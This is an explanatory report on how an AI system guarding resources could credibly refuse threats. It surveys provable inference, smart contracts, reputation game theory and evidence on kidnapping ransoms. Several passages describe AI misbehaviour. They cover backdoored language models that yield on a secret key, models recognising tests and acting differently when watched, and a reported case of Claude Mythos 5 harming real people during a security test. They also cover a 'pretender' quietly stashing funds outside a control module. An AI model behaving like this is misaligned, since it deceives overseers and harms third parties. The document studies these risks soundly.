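A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. The developer of an AI system first publishes a commitment to its network, which works much like a hash. With each reply, the developer supplies a proof that the committed network produces that reply from that input. Alice can check the proof without seeing the network or trusting the chip or its owner. Owning the machine doesn't help a pretender, because a different network's reply would have no valid proof.

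Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system of this kind called FlashProve. It is meant to let users check that a reply came from the model the provider named, and not from a cheaper substitute or an attacker. The prototype is for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times as much work as producing it. If a reply took ten seconds of computing, the proof would take about 12 to 16 minutes on the same equipment. A protector could spend that long on a rare decision to hand over a network, but not on every message.

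This overhead has fallen quickly, but in February 2026 *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a language model normally. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) had reported an overhead of only 10 to 20 times, but for networks no larger than GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

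Newer systems handle much larger models, although their speeds are hard to compare. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens (pieces of words) per second for the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 GPU. Another system takes 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on one processor core. noze warns that the ratio between the two speeds does not measure progress, because the hardware, models and conditions all differ. By mid-August 2026, Attestable had not said which proof method it used, so outsiders could not examine whether a false proof could pass the check.

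Such a proof comes with Bob's reply, but Alice decides whether to threaten him before he replies. Proofs of his earlier replies and random checks on his everyday work would not establish which program will answer her threat, because a pretender could run the committed network for a year and switch to another when the threat arrives.

The developer could solve this by making the proof a condition of payment. If the system that holds Bob's money carries out only instructions with a valid proof, a substitute network cannot spend the money. Alice would then have to inspect the system that checks the proofs, which is a conventional program and much simpler than the network. This would establish which network makes the decisions, but Alice would still not know what it will decide.

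### Other ways to make the payment

Even a perfect proof of what one machine is running does not rule out that another system or a person could give in to a threat. Italy's freeze on ransom payments left the same gap.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. Besides zero-knowledge proofs, they discussed recomputation, in which an inspector runs the same input on a trusted machine and compares the results. They also discussed analog sensors, which might show that a building uses more electricity than the declared programs need. Staff interviews could also help, because hiding a second system requires people to keep quiet about it.

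None of these methods would reliably uncover a memorized password. It is safer to design the resource so that only the attested program can access it, for example by encrypting it with a key that only that program holds.

### What a blockchain contract can bind

A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program stored on it that all of them run. Bob could place $50,000 in a contract that pays only a fixed list of suppliers. Alice could read the contract and see that neither Bob nor his developer can withdraw the money to pay her. She would not need an attestation, because the published program is the one that runs. But she would have to check that the program has no function for changing the list, since developers often include one to correct mistakes.

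The contract controls only what the blockchain records, such as digital money and permissions that other machines look up there. It cannot stop an engineer from connecting Alice's equipment to Bob's computers, or stop Bob from telling her a password. A contract that penalises yielding also works only if the yielding is detected. If Bob overpays a company that Alice secretly owns, the blockchain records an ordinary purchase. Sun and colleagues raise the general problem that the information entering a commitment may not match the real world.

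Sun and colleagues distinguish contracts that rely on mathematical proofs from those that rely on monitoring and penalties. In 2023, most real systems used penalties because proofs were too expensive. Penalties work badly when someone can gain far more by breaking the rules than they would lose to the penalty, and the paper cites incidents in which attackers exploited this imbalance and caused losses of $20 million.

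The people who operate a blockchain also have their own interests. Those who add new entries can see what others have submitted and profit by placing their own transactions before or after it. Alice might pay one of them to delay Bob's commitment while she makes her threat.

A contract can also fail. In 2016, attackers exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $50 million. Ethereum's users then adopted a new version of the blockchain that returned the money to investors. A large enough group can therefore overrule a contract, although this takes far more people than overruling a company's software. If Alice threatened enough people, she might hope that users would overrule the contract and release Bob's money to save those people.

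### Why having a neural network's weights is not enough

A neural network often has many billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it uses a large share of them to calculate each reply. No single weight means "refuse", and Alice cannot read the network's rule about threats anywhere in the file the way she can read the refusal in Bob's one-line program.

She also cannot try every possible threat on the network. A message of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, could take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. Most are nonsense, but she could miss an unusual one that makes Bob yield.

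A developer could also hide such a message deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. Anyone with a secret key can then slightly alter an input to get the answer they want.

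The first method works on any classifier. The altered program checks each input for a hidden digital signature and behaves normally unless it finds one. An outsider who can only submit inputs and see the answers has no feasible way to find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. This result assumes that forging digital signatures is infeasible, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on. However, an outsider who can read the altered program may notice the part that checks signatures.

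Their second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete network and its training data. The trainer follows the normal training procedure but chooses the supposedly random starting numbers in a special way. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network. They proved this for simple networks with one hidden layer, but not for language models.

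*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends these results to deeper networks, but the extension works only if the developer first scrambles the program with a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow for practical use. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns and colleagues, 2024) presents backdoors built into language models that an inspector with full access cannot trigger without the key, though the inspector might still notice something odd in the model.

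*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that an inspector can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Its guarantees cover tasks with a simple mathematical structure, and deciding whether to give in to a threat has no known structure of that kind. Alice could also ask to supply the random starting numbers and watch the training. That would block the second method of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, but a developer could still hide, among billions of training examples, some that teach the network to yield in rare cases.

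If Bob only pretends to refuse threats, its developer might want a backdoor to secretly order it to yield. Even if Bob's refusal is genuine, a supplier could plant a backdoor that makes Bob yield and sell the key to Alice. Bob's developer might then sincerely vouch for a refusal that Alice knew how to switch off.

### How far interpretability has come

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity. If it could fully explain how Bob responds to threats, Alice could treat his network more like a readable program. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand networks' mechanisms by breaking them into understandable parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team has also moved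 away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Translating a network's internal activity into ordinary language has been more successful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes a list of internal numbers in words, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description. The more accurately the second copy recovers them, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

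The training does not directly reward true descriptions, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Lindsey says Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The translations could give Alice useful evidence about a particular decision, but they could not assure her that no threat would make Bob yield. A pretender's developer could also train it until a known translation tool stopped revealing its willingness to yield.

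Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and a review of research on five sources of evidence about AI systems, including their behaviour, written reasoning and internal activity. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless developers act to preserve them.

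### Tests that the system can recognise

If tests were like real threats, Alice would not need many of them. A protector that yielded to a third of threats at random would refuse eight in a row less than 4 per cent of the time, so eight refusals would be fairly strong evidence that Bob's chance of yielding is below one third. But if Bob can recognise a test, he can refuse all eight and still yield to the first real threat.

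Current models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A pretender might recognise 96 per cent of tests and refuse in each of them, but yield whenever it takes a threat to be real. Alice would see it yield only in the 4 per cent of her tests that it mistook for real threats. That rate is low enough to deter even the threatener that loses only $50 by walking away, yet the pretender would yield to every threat that it recognised as real.

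A model that suspects it is being tested is not necessarily pretending. It may suspect a test just as often in ordinary use, so its suspicion doesn't help it tell the two apart, or it may behave the same way whatever it suspects. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic audit in which 43 per cent of transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a significant choice by Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and Alice would need to know both about Bob.

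She could also ask Bob what he would do, but a model's answers and actions can differ. In July 2026, during a security test at the same British institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

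This gap matters for threats because Bob's refusal may depend on whether he believes the hostages exist. He might sincerely predict that he would refuse even if real people would be harmed, though he has only ever refused when he thought the people were imaginary.

### Changes after the inspection

Even if Alice is satisfied with everything she inspects, Bob's developer may be able to retrain him later or order him to give in to a threat. A published update policy is only another promise that the developer could break. A system that accepts no updates would be better evidence, as would one that accepts them only with signatures from several organisations that are unlikely to agree under pressure.

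A compulsory delay works like the time lock on a bank vault. If every change takes 30 days to take effect, the developer cannot release the money in time for a deadline of noon tomorrow. But Alice can also read the rule and set her deadline for the 31st day. So a delay helps mainly against threats that she cannot keep up for long, perhaps because the police would find her.

Giving up the power to change an AI system is dangerous. UK AISI says developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended, so a responsible developer will want to be able to stop or repair Bob. The developer could keep the power to switch him off while giving up the power to make him give in to threats. Alice could then demand that the developer switch him off, which might be what she wanted if he guards a network she hopes to enter. The network would have to stay locked while he is off to make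 that demand useless.

### Alternatives when the systems remain opaque

Future AI systems may find each other as hard to read as people find human brains. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers how they could still make believable commitments. One possibility is an arbitrator, a much more powerful system that examines the others and reports whether their commitments are genuine. Several rivals would build it together so that none of them could secretly bias it. Bob would let the arbitrator examine him, and it would tell Alice whether he would really refuse to yield to threats.

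Leskelä's main worry is that the benefits of trust might not justify the resources the arbitrator would need, since it would have to grow with the systems it judges to stay far ahead of them. Greater intelligence may not be enough either. Despite years of effort, people cannot predict the behaviour of the nematode worm *C. elegans* from a map of its 302 nerve cells. An arbitrator might therefore have to judge Bob partly by his history and by small inconsistencies in his behaviour, which a capable pretender would try to avoid.

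Another possibility is a chain of trust, which requires no new central institution. Suppose that Alice shares many components with a third system, Carol, and so understands her well, while Carol trusts Bob because of their shared history. Carol can then vouch for Bob to Alice. This works only where suitable similarities and histories already exist, and Leskelä considers it uncertain whether the sketch could become a practical system. Trust also weakens along the chain. If each of three steps is 90 per cent reliable, Alice ends up 73 per cent sure, and a fourth step would bring her below the two thirds needed to deter her. Carol might also lie for Bob because of the history that makes her trust him.

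AI systems could instead redesign themselves to be easier to read, perhaps by dividing their reasoning into parts that others can examine separately. Leskelä suggests that early systems might be poor at making commitments, and that later ones might become transparent because it gets them better deals. However, a readable design may be less capable, and its parts may not be separate. Bob could also arrange to yield anyway before the redesign, for example by setting up another program elsewhere with orders to pay. Alice would then find nothing wrong in the new Bob, who might have no record of the other program.

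Leskelä thinks these collaborative methods favour peaceful commitments over threats. The methods require the other side to take part in a demanding examination, and the target of a threat can refuse to listen. Bob likewise cannot make Alice consult the arbitrator about him, but she has a reason to, since she loses $500 whenever she threatens a protector that refuses to give in.

A developer could also delegate the decision to a separate AI system with different goals. Leskelä compares this to a company that makes its manager responsible for staying in a market regardless of profits, so that rivals cannot scare the manager away. Bob's developer might put the money under the control of a guardian whose only goal is to keep it. A threat to harm people would give this guardian no reason to pay. But if the guardian is another large neural network, its goals are as hard for Alice to verify as Bob's.

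### A small verified module

The guardian could instead be a small conventional program of the kind already described, running on its own device and holding the only key to the contested resources. Bob's network could request a payment, but the guardian would pay only if a fixed rule allowed it, for example if the recipient was a supplier on its list. The network would remain opaque, but it could not pay Alice even if it tried.

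Engineers have already verified useful conventional programs. For example, seL4, an operating system kernel that has run on unmanned military helicopters, has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Work from Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* suggests that language models make such verification feasible on a much larger scale, so the module could follow a more useful rule than refusing everything.

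A proof about the module still depends on the program that checks it. The researcher Tristan Stérin used an AI model to look for bugs in proof checkers and found seven ways to make the checker Rocq accept a proof of a false statement. Rocq's developers have fixed these errors, and Alice could reduce the risk further by using several independent checkers.

Alice would also have to know that the verified program is the one on the device. Because the device is small and cheap, the developer could build ten and let her choose nine to take apart. If the developer had rigged one, it would have only a one in ten chance of escaping inspection. Alice's representatives could then seal the remaining device and watch it with cameras. Doing the same with a data centre full of AI chips would be far more expensive.

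Whether the module controls the resource depends on what Alice demands. It can protect digital money well, because nobody can spend the money without the key, but it cannot protect a password that Bob already knows. It can only partly protect computing capacity, because Bob's network needs to use the computers to guard people. The module could refuse to transfer the computers to Alice while the network secretly ran her calculations on them. The developer could limit the network to approved tasks, but would then need to show that none of those tasks could be used to hide Alice's calculations.

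The rule also has to work in unforeseen events. Leskelä points out that automatic devices are inflexible and hard to correct, and that unexpected conditions such as unusual weather have nearly led nuclear warning systems to start a war by mistake. A module that wrongly withheld money would do less damage, but it might prevent Bob from buying medicine during an epidemic because the only supplier was not on the list. If the developer adds an exception for emergencies, Alice can try to cause an emergency that triggers it.

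The module therefore avoids the hardest problem, predicting what a neural network will do, but only for resources that nothing else can release. Suppose Alice is 99 per cent sure of the proof and 95 per cent sure of each of the other three conditions. She is then about 85 per cent confident that Bob will refuse. That is enough to deter her if she always carries out her threats, but not if she can walk away for $50.

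Leskelä warns that the intelligent agent behind a simple commitment device can still arrange its surroundings so that it can break the commitment. Before any threat arrives, Bob's network could save money outside the module by asking for slightly more than each purchase needs and having a cooperative supplier hold the difference. Alice's inspectors would find nothing wrong with the module, but she could still demand the money the supplier was holding.

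## What a track record of refusals proves

Alice could also judge Bob by what he did when others threatened him, without needing access to his code or hardware. Governments and kidnappers already judge each other partly this way. But an AI that only pretends it will never yield can also refuse threats, and it will whenever it expects the resulting reputation to prevent more losses than the refusal causes.

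### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that costs both sides money. Sharing is cheaper in any single town, but it seems sensible to fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

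Selten showed that this plan fails if the rivals know the number of towns and know that the chain cares only about money. Suppose that 20 threateners approach Bob one after another. Each demands $1,000 and can do him $1,500 of harm. If Bob refuses, the threatener always carries out its threat and spends $500 doing so. Refusing therefore costs Bob $500 more than paying.

When the last threatener arrives, Bob has no later ones to deter, so he pays. The second-to-last threatener can work out that Bob will pay the last one whatever happens now. Refusing would gain Bob nothing, so he pays this one too. The same argument applies to each earlier threatener, back to the first. So all 20 threaten Bob, and he loses $20,000.

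### How a small doubt restores deterrence

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that this chain of reasoning fails if the threateners are slightly unsure about Bob. Suppose they think there is a 5 per cent chance that he is a genuine refuser. Otherwise, he is a pretender who does whatever minimises his losses in the long run.

If a pretender pays once, everyone learns that it isn't a genuine refuser, and all the remaining threateners will demand money too. When many threateners remain, the pretender loses less by accepting $1,500 of harm and keeping its reputation than by paying. So it would refuse, as a genuine refuser would. The threateners foresee this and leave Bob alone.

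The chance of Bob being genuine that is needed to deter a threatener depends on how many are left. The last one knows that a pretender will give in, so it stays away only if the chance is above two thirds, as in the single threat game. With two left, a smaller chance is enough, because a pretender may refuse the first to convince the second that he is genuine.

Suppose 40 of 90 protectors are genuine and two threateners remain. If all 50 pretenders refused the first threat, fewer than half of the 90 refusers would be genuine, so the last threatener would threaten them all and the pretenders would have gained nothing by refusing. If all 50 paid, the last threatener would trust every refusal, so a pretender could have spent an extra $500 to refuse the first threat and saved $1,000 on the last.

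In equilibrium, 20 pretenders refuse and 30 pay. Of the 60 protectors that refuse, 40 are genuine. Because this is exactly two thirds, the last threatener is indifferent between threatening a refuser and not. It threatens refusers half the time, which makes a refusal worth exactly the extra $500 it costs. The first threatener has nothing to gain from a threat, because 60 of the 90 protectors, also two thirds, would refuse.

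With two threateners left, Bob therefore deters the next threat if the chance that he is genuine is above 40 in 90, or (2/3)². Each additional threatener multiplies this threshold by two thirds, so with *n* left, including the one now deciding, the threshold is (2/3)ⁿ.

| Threateners still to come | Chance of a genuine refuser needed to deter the next one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 20% |
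| 7 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 0.03% |

A 5 per cent chance that Bob is genuine is enough to deter a threatener when eight are left, but not when seven are, so the first 13 of the 20 leave him alone. The fourteenth threatens him. If Bob is only pretending, he refuses this threat about 55 per cent of the time. If he refuses, the next threatener raises its estimate that he is genuine from 5 to 8.8 per cent, and each further refusal multiplies the estimate by one and a half. A pretender that has refused every earlier threat will still pay when the last threatener makes its demand.

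The effect fades because a pretender refuses threats only to deter later ones, and fewer of those remain as the end approaches. If Bob's developer announces the date on which it will shut him down, Alice can wait until just before then to threaten him. She could also make one demand so large that his reputation in later threats matters little by comparison. A protector is safer if nobody can tell which threat will be the last.

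In this model, a long record of refusals can deter threats without proving that Bob is genuine. If one of the first 12 threateners made a threat by mistake, Bob would refuse whether or not he was genuine, so the others would still put the chance that he was genuine at 5 per cent. They would stay away because they could predict that he would refuse them too.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982) developed similar models in a companion article. Kreps and Wilson explain that even a less direct kind of doubt can be enough. Every threatener might know that Bob is a pretender but be unsure whether the others know. Bob would then still refuse to yield in order to impress the others, so even a threatener that knew he was pretending would expect him to refuse.

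The result depends on what the threateners are unsure about. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any outcome by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and they say that game theory doesn't help in choosing it. The result also depends on the threateners' costs. If carrying out a threat cost each of them $50 instead of $500, a 5 per cent chance that Bob was genuine would deter the next threatener only if at least 62 were still to come.

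### When people are the hostages

Refusing is cheap when the harm is only $1,500. If the harm is $10,000, as in the earlier examples, refusing costs Bob $9,000 more than paying. Each later threat he deters saves him $1,000, so a pretender has to deter nine of them to break even.

That assumes a threat in the distant future matters as much as one today. Suppose instead that each later threat counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, perhaps because each threat has a one-in-ten chance of being the last. Even an endless series of deterred threats is then worth only $1,000 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …), or $9,000. If the factor is any lower, Kreps and Wilson's analysis implies that a pretender pays the first threatener. With a harm of $1,500, a pretender would pay the first threatener only if the factor fell below one third.

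A pretender would not copy such an expensive refusal, so a single one shows that Bob is genuine. But until he has refused once, he deters threateners only if they already think he is more than two-thirds likely to be genuine. Some people have to suffer the $10,000 harm before the record exists, and they may gain nothing from the safety it brings to others.

Bob could try to build a record by refusing smaller threats. Suppose he refuses ten demands for $100, each backed by a threat of $150 in harm. He loses $1,500, when paying would have cost him $1,000. If this record later deters a single $1,000 demand, Bob comes out $500 ahead, even if he was only pretending and would have paid it. Alice should therefore give little weight to refusals that cost Bob much less than the harm she is threatening.

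Alice may have a reputation to protect as well. Kreps and Wilson also study two players who meet repeatedly, each suspecting that the other might enjoy the fight. In the case of threats, Alice might gain from carrying them out, or she might only be imitating a threatener that does. Both sides then hold out and lose money, each hoping that the other will give in first. The longer either side holds out, the more convincing it becomes.

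In the version where threats follow each other continuously, Alice and Bob are evenly matched at a harm of $1,500 if they are equally likely to be genuine. At a harm of $10,000, they are evenly matched if there is a 90 per cent chance that Bob is genuine and a 15 per cent chance that Alice is. Bob needs a far stronger reputation because he loses much more than Alice does by holding out.

A record of refusals is more useful against many threateners that each appear once. Kreps and Wilson find that such opponents have little reason to fight to build a reputation, and usually stay away unless they gain from the fight itself.

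### Whether governments learn from each other's records

Political scientists disagree about whether governments acquire a reputation for resolve, meaning a willingness to risk war. Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders attribute an opponent's retreat to its circumstances, so backing down does not make it look weak, but that they attribute unwelcome firmness to its character. If threateners reason this way, refusals would help Bob's reputation more than concessions would harm it.

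Daryl Press was more sceptical. He studied European politics in the 1930s and the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers used an opponent's earlier retreats to predict what it would do. They looked instead at the opponent's military power and how much it had at stake.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, replied that Press had looked too late. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used past behaviour to estimate how much the opponent cares, and they then concentrate on new information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that because Britain had not used force to keep Rhodesia, it would not fight for the islands either. A historian who read only the discussions held after the invasion would find no sign of this reasoning. The inference was wrong, since Britain did fight.

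To test whether retreats invite challenges, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a database of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other. They gave a country a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and a good one if it had fought and won. They let both reputations fade to nothing over ten years.

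A country that had yielded in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for a decade. This estimate accounts for military strength, alliances, distance and the number of disputes the country had recently been in. Winning had a smaller effect, as a country without a military victory in the past ten years was 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

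The effect was weaker for onlookers. Yielding made a challenge from countries other than the one that had won the concession about 60 per cent more likely. The effect also depended on what the dispute was about. A country that had yielded over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while yielding over other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges.

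These are correlations, and a country that yields may be vulnerable in ways the database does not record. But the result held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times, which rules out lasting differences between pairs as the explanation. In the magazine War on the Rocks, they also cite research showing that governments face more challenges after making concessions to separatist rebels. A critic replied in the same magazine, accepting that past behaviour probably influences adversaries but denying that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another.

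The disagreement has since narrowed. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2021), one of whom had been a party to the dispute, reviewed newer books on the subject. They saw an important step towards consensus that reputation matters, with more attention to when it does.

The most useful finding for a protector is that a past refusal is better evidence about similar threats than about different ones. If Bob has refused to hand over money, Alice learns something about her chance of getting money from him, but much less about whether he would open a network to save a hospital.

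### Whose record it is

In the chain-store model, every later threatener sees each response and knows that it was Bob's. In practice, threateners would need evidence of both. Bob's developer could publish a list of the threats he has refused but leave out any that he gave in to. The developer could also stage threats against him and announce his refusals. Independent reports of the harm that followed would be better evidence, because someone faking refusals is unlikely to let people suffer just to make them convincing.

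Alice also has to decide whether the protector she faces is the same one that refused. Governments have a similar problem when a rival country changes leaders. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared countries still led by the person who had backed down with countries where that person had left office, and found no significant difference in how often others challenged them. A new leader seems to inherit the old one's record, perhaps because the country's army, interests and institutions stay much the same.

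An update to an AI system can change a lot or almost nothing, and an outsider may be unable to tell which. Suppose Alice is certain that the original Bob would refuse, and thinks each update has a 95 per cent chance of preserving his refusal. After eight updates she is only 66 per cent sure that he would still refuse, which is just too low to deter her.

Updates also weaken a pretender's reason to refuse. If its successor will start with a clean record and the pretender does not care what happens to that successor, the last threat before the update is like the last threat in the series. With $10,000 at stake, a pretender will pay at once if its chance of being replaced after each threat is above one in ten.

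A developer could link the record to a hash of Bob's files, but any update changes the hash. Separating the part of Bob that decides about threats from the rest would help. If a small verified module controls the contested resources, the developer can keep that module for years while updating the neural network around it, and the module's record stays relevant.

Copies of an AI may share one record. If a thousand copies of Bob have the same files and instructions, a refusal by one is strong evidence of how the others would respond to the same threat. Together they can build a record much faster than a single system could, but a concession by any one of them discredits them all. Alice would also have to check that the developer had not given some copies different instructions.

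Each copy may also be tempted to let the others do the refusing. If a copy cares only about the people it guards, it loses $10,000 by refusing, while most of the benefit goes to people guarded by other copies. It has a reason to refuse only if it counts those people's losses as its own, or if its developer has left it no choice.

A protector that has yielded could come back under a new name, so Alice has reason to be wary of one with no history. But a protector that really would refuse may also have no history, because threateners who are deterred never make a threat for it to refuse. In the example with 20 threateners, the first 13 stay away, so observers see no refusals and can't distinguish Bob from a protector that owned nothing worth demanding.

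A successful record therefore stops growing, and it may go out of date as Bob and his circumstances change. Most threateners that still test a well-known refuser will be ones that nobody can deter. The refuser's recent history may be largely refusals followed by harm, so an observer could conclude that refusing does not work.

### Whether refusing ransoms prevents kidnappings

Kidnapping is the closest human case, because a government that refuses to pay leaves its own citizens in danger. Brazil and Uruguay tried opposite policies at about the same time. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a paper for the research organisation RAND, reviews both cases.

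In September 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the kidnapped American ambassador. Guerrillas there then kidnapped more diplomats and demanded more prisoners, and the government released 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was abducted that December. In 1970, Uruguay refused to release 150 prisoners in exchange for Dan Mitrione, an American adviser, and his kidnappers murdered him. They kidnapped the British ambassador a few months later anyway. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in both countries, which Jenkins attributes mainly to the suppression of the groups responsible.

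The strongest statistical evidence for refusing comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They studied political kidnappings in three groups of countries between 1978 and 2013, and estimated how the kidnappers' success in winning concessions affected the number of later kidnappings. Their model allows the rate of kidnapping to shift at unknown dates. They estimated that concessions led to between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26 and 57 per cent more over the whole period.

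In an interview with Horner for *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), Sandler summarised the result as trading one hostage for another. He added that Americans would be the most frequent targets whatever their government did, but that paying would make matters worse.

The policies differed less in practice than in public. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers obtained a concession from anyone, according to the same research:

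| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

If a kidnapper used the figures for 2001–2013 as probabilities, the choice between an American and a citizen of a paying country would matter only if the lowest chance of payment they would accept were between about 11 and 24 per cent. This corresponds to a ransom roughly three to eight times the cost of a failed kidnapping. The kidnapper would take either hostage if they hoped for a larger ransom, and neither if they hoped for a smaller one.

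Other researchers find no sign that refusing ransom protects anyone. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) collected the cases of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. The hostages included 148 Italians, 143 French citizens, 137 Britons and 225 Americans, the largest group. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Jenkins reaches the same conclusion from a database covering 1970 to 2016, and argues that kidnappers often seize whoever is available.

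The policy seems to affect what happens to the hostages. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), but only 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans. Jenkins warns that hostility to the United States probably explains part of this gap.

Neither side's evidence settles the question. Counts by nationality do not show how many citizens of each country were living or travelling where kidnappers could reach them, so Americans might be frequent victims because more of them are abroad. Brandt and colleagues avoid this problem by following the same groups of countries over time. But a worsening conflict could increase both kidnappings and ransoms, and Jenkins thinks that other circumstances behind their results need a closer look.

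The answer may depend on what the kidnappers want. Americans made up 19 per cent of the hostages that New America counted, but only 6 per cent (eight of 130) of those taken by al-Qaeda and its affiliates. Those groups came to rely heavily on ransoms, so they may have preferred hostages whose governments paid. They also operated in former French colonies in North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find. The Islamic State and its predecessors, by contrast, murdered 13 of their 15 American hostages. Jenkins points out that a kidnapper can gain publicity, recruits or revenge without any concession, and refusing does not prevent that.

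Refusal can also move the threat to someone else. When Argentina's government refused kidnappers' demands in the 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A rival AI that expected Bob to refuse might likewise threaten his developer, or another protector with a weaker record of refusal.

Jenkins considers arresting kidnappers and destroying their organisations the most effective way to reduce kidnapping. In the threat game, this kind of punishment makes threats less attractive to rivals, which helps a protector even if nobody fully believes it will refuse to yield.

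France's experience shows that starting a new record of refusals can put hostages in more danger. After a failed rescue attempt in 2010, President Nicolas Sarkozy announced a tougher policy of fewer ransoms and more rescues. Of the 16 French hostage deaths that New America recorded, 12 came after that rescue attempt. France still paid some ransoms, including to the Islamic State in 2014, so kidnappers could still expect money.

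### Secret payments

Several European governments paid ransoms to al-Qaeda while trying to keep a record of refusing, according to a 2014 New York Times investigation by Rukmini Callimachi. In 2003, Islamic extremists held 32 European tourists in the Sahara. A German official flew to Mali with €5 million that his government had budgeted as humanitarian aid. Six senior diplomats involved in the exchange confirmed that both sides knew the money was for the kidnappers.

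Callimachi found that al-Qaeda and its direct affiliates had received at least $125 million in ransoms since 2008. The price of a hostage had risen from about $200,000 in 2003 to as much as $10 million. Campbell's *Kidnapping, Ransoms, and the Sahel* reports that Callimachi's figures included $58.1 million from France, $12.4 million from Switzerland, $11 million from Spain and $3.2 million from Austria. All four countries had signed agreements to stop paying, and all officially denied paying.

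The denials may have helped these governments with voters and allies, but the kidnappers knew they had been paid. They also shared what they learned. In 2004 an al-Qaeda operative published a guide to kidnapping that praised the negotiations in the Sahara. Callimachi told PBS News Hour about a letter in which one al-Qaeda unit blamed a commander for accepting a low ransom because he had negotiated it without the leaders in Pakistan. Kidnappers who share information this way can keep a more accurate record of who pays than the public can.

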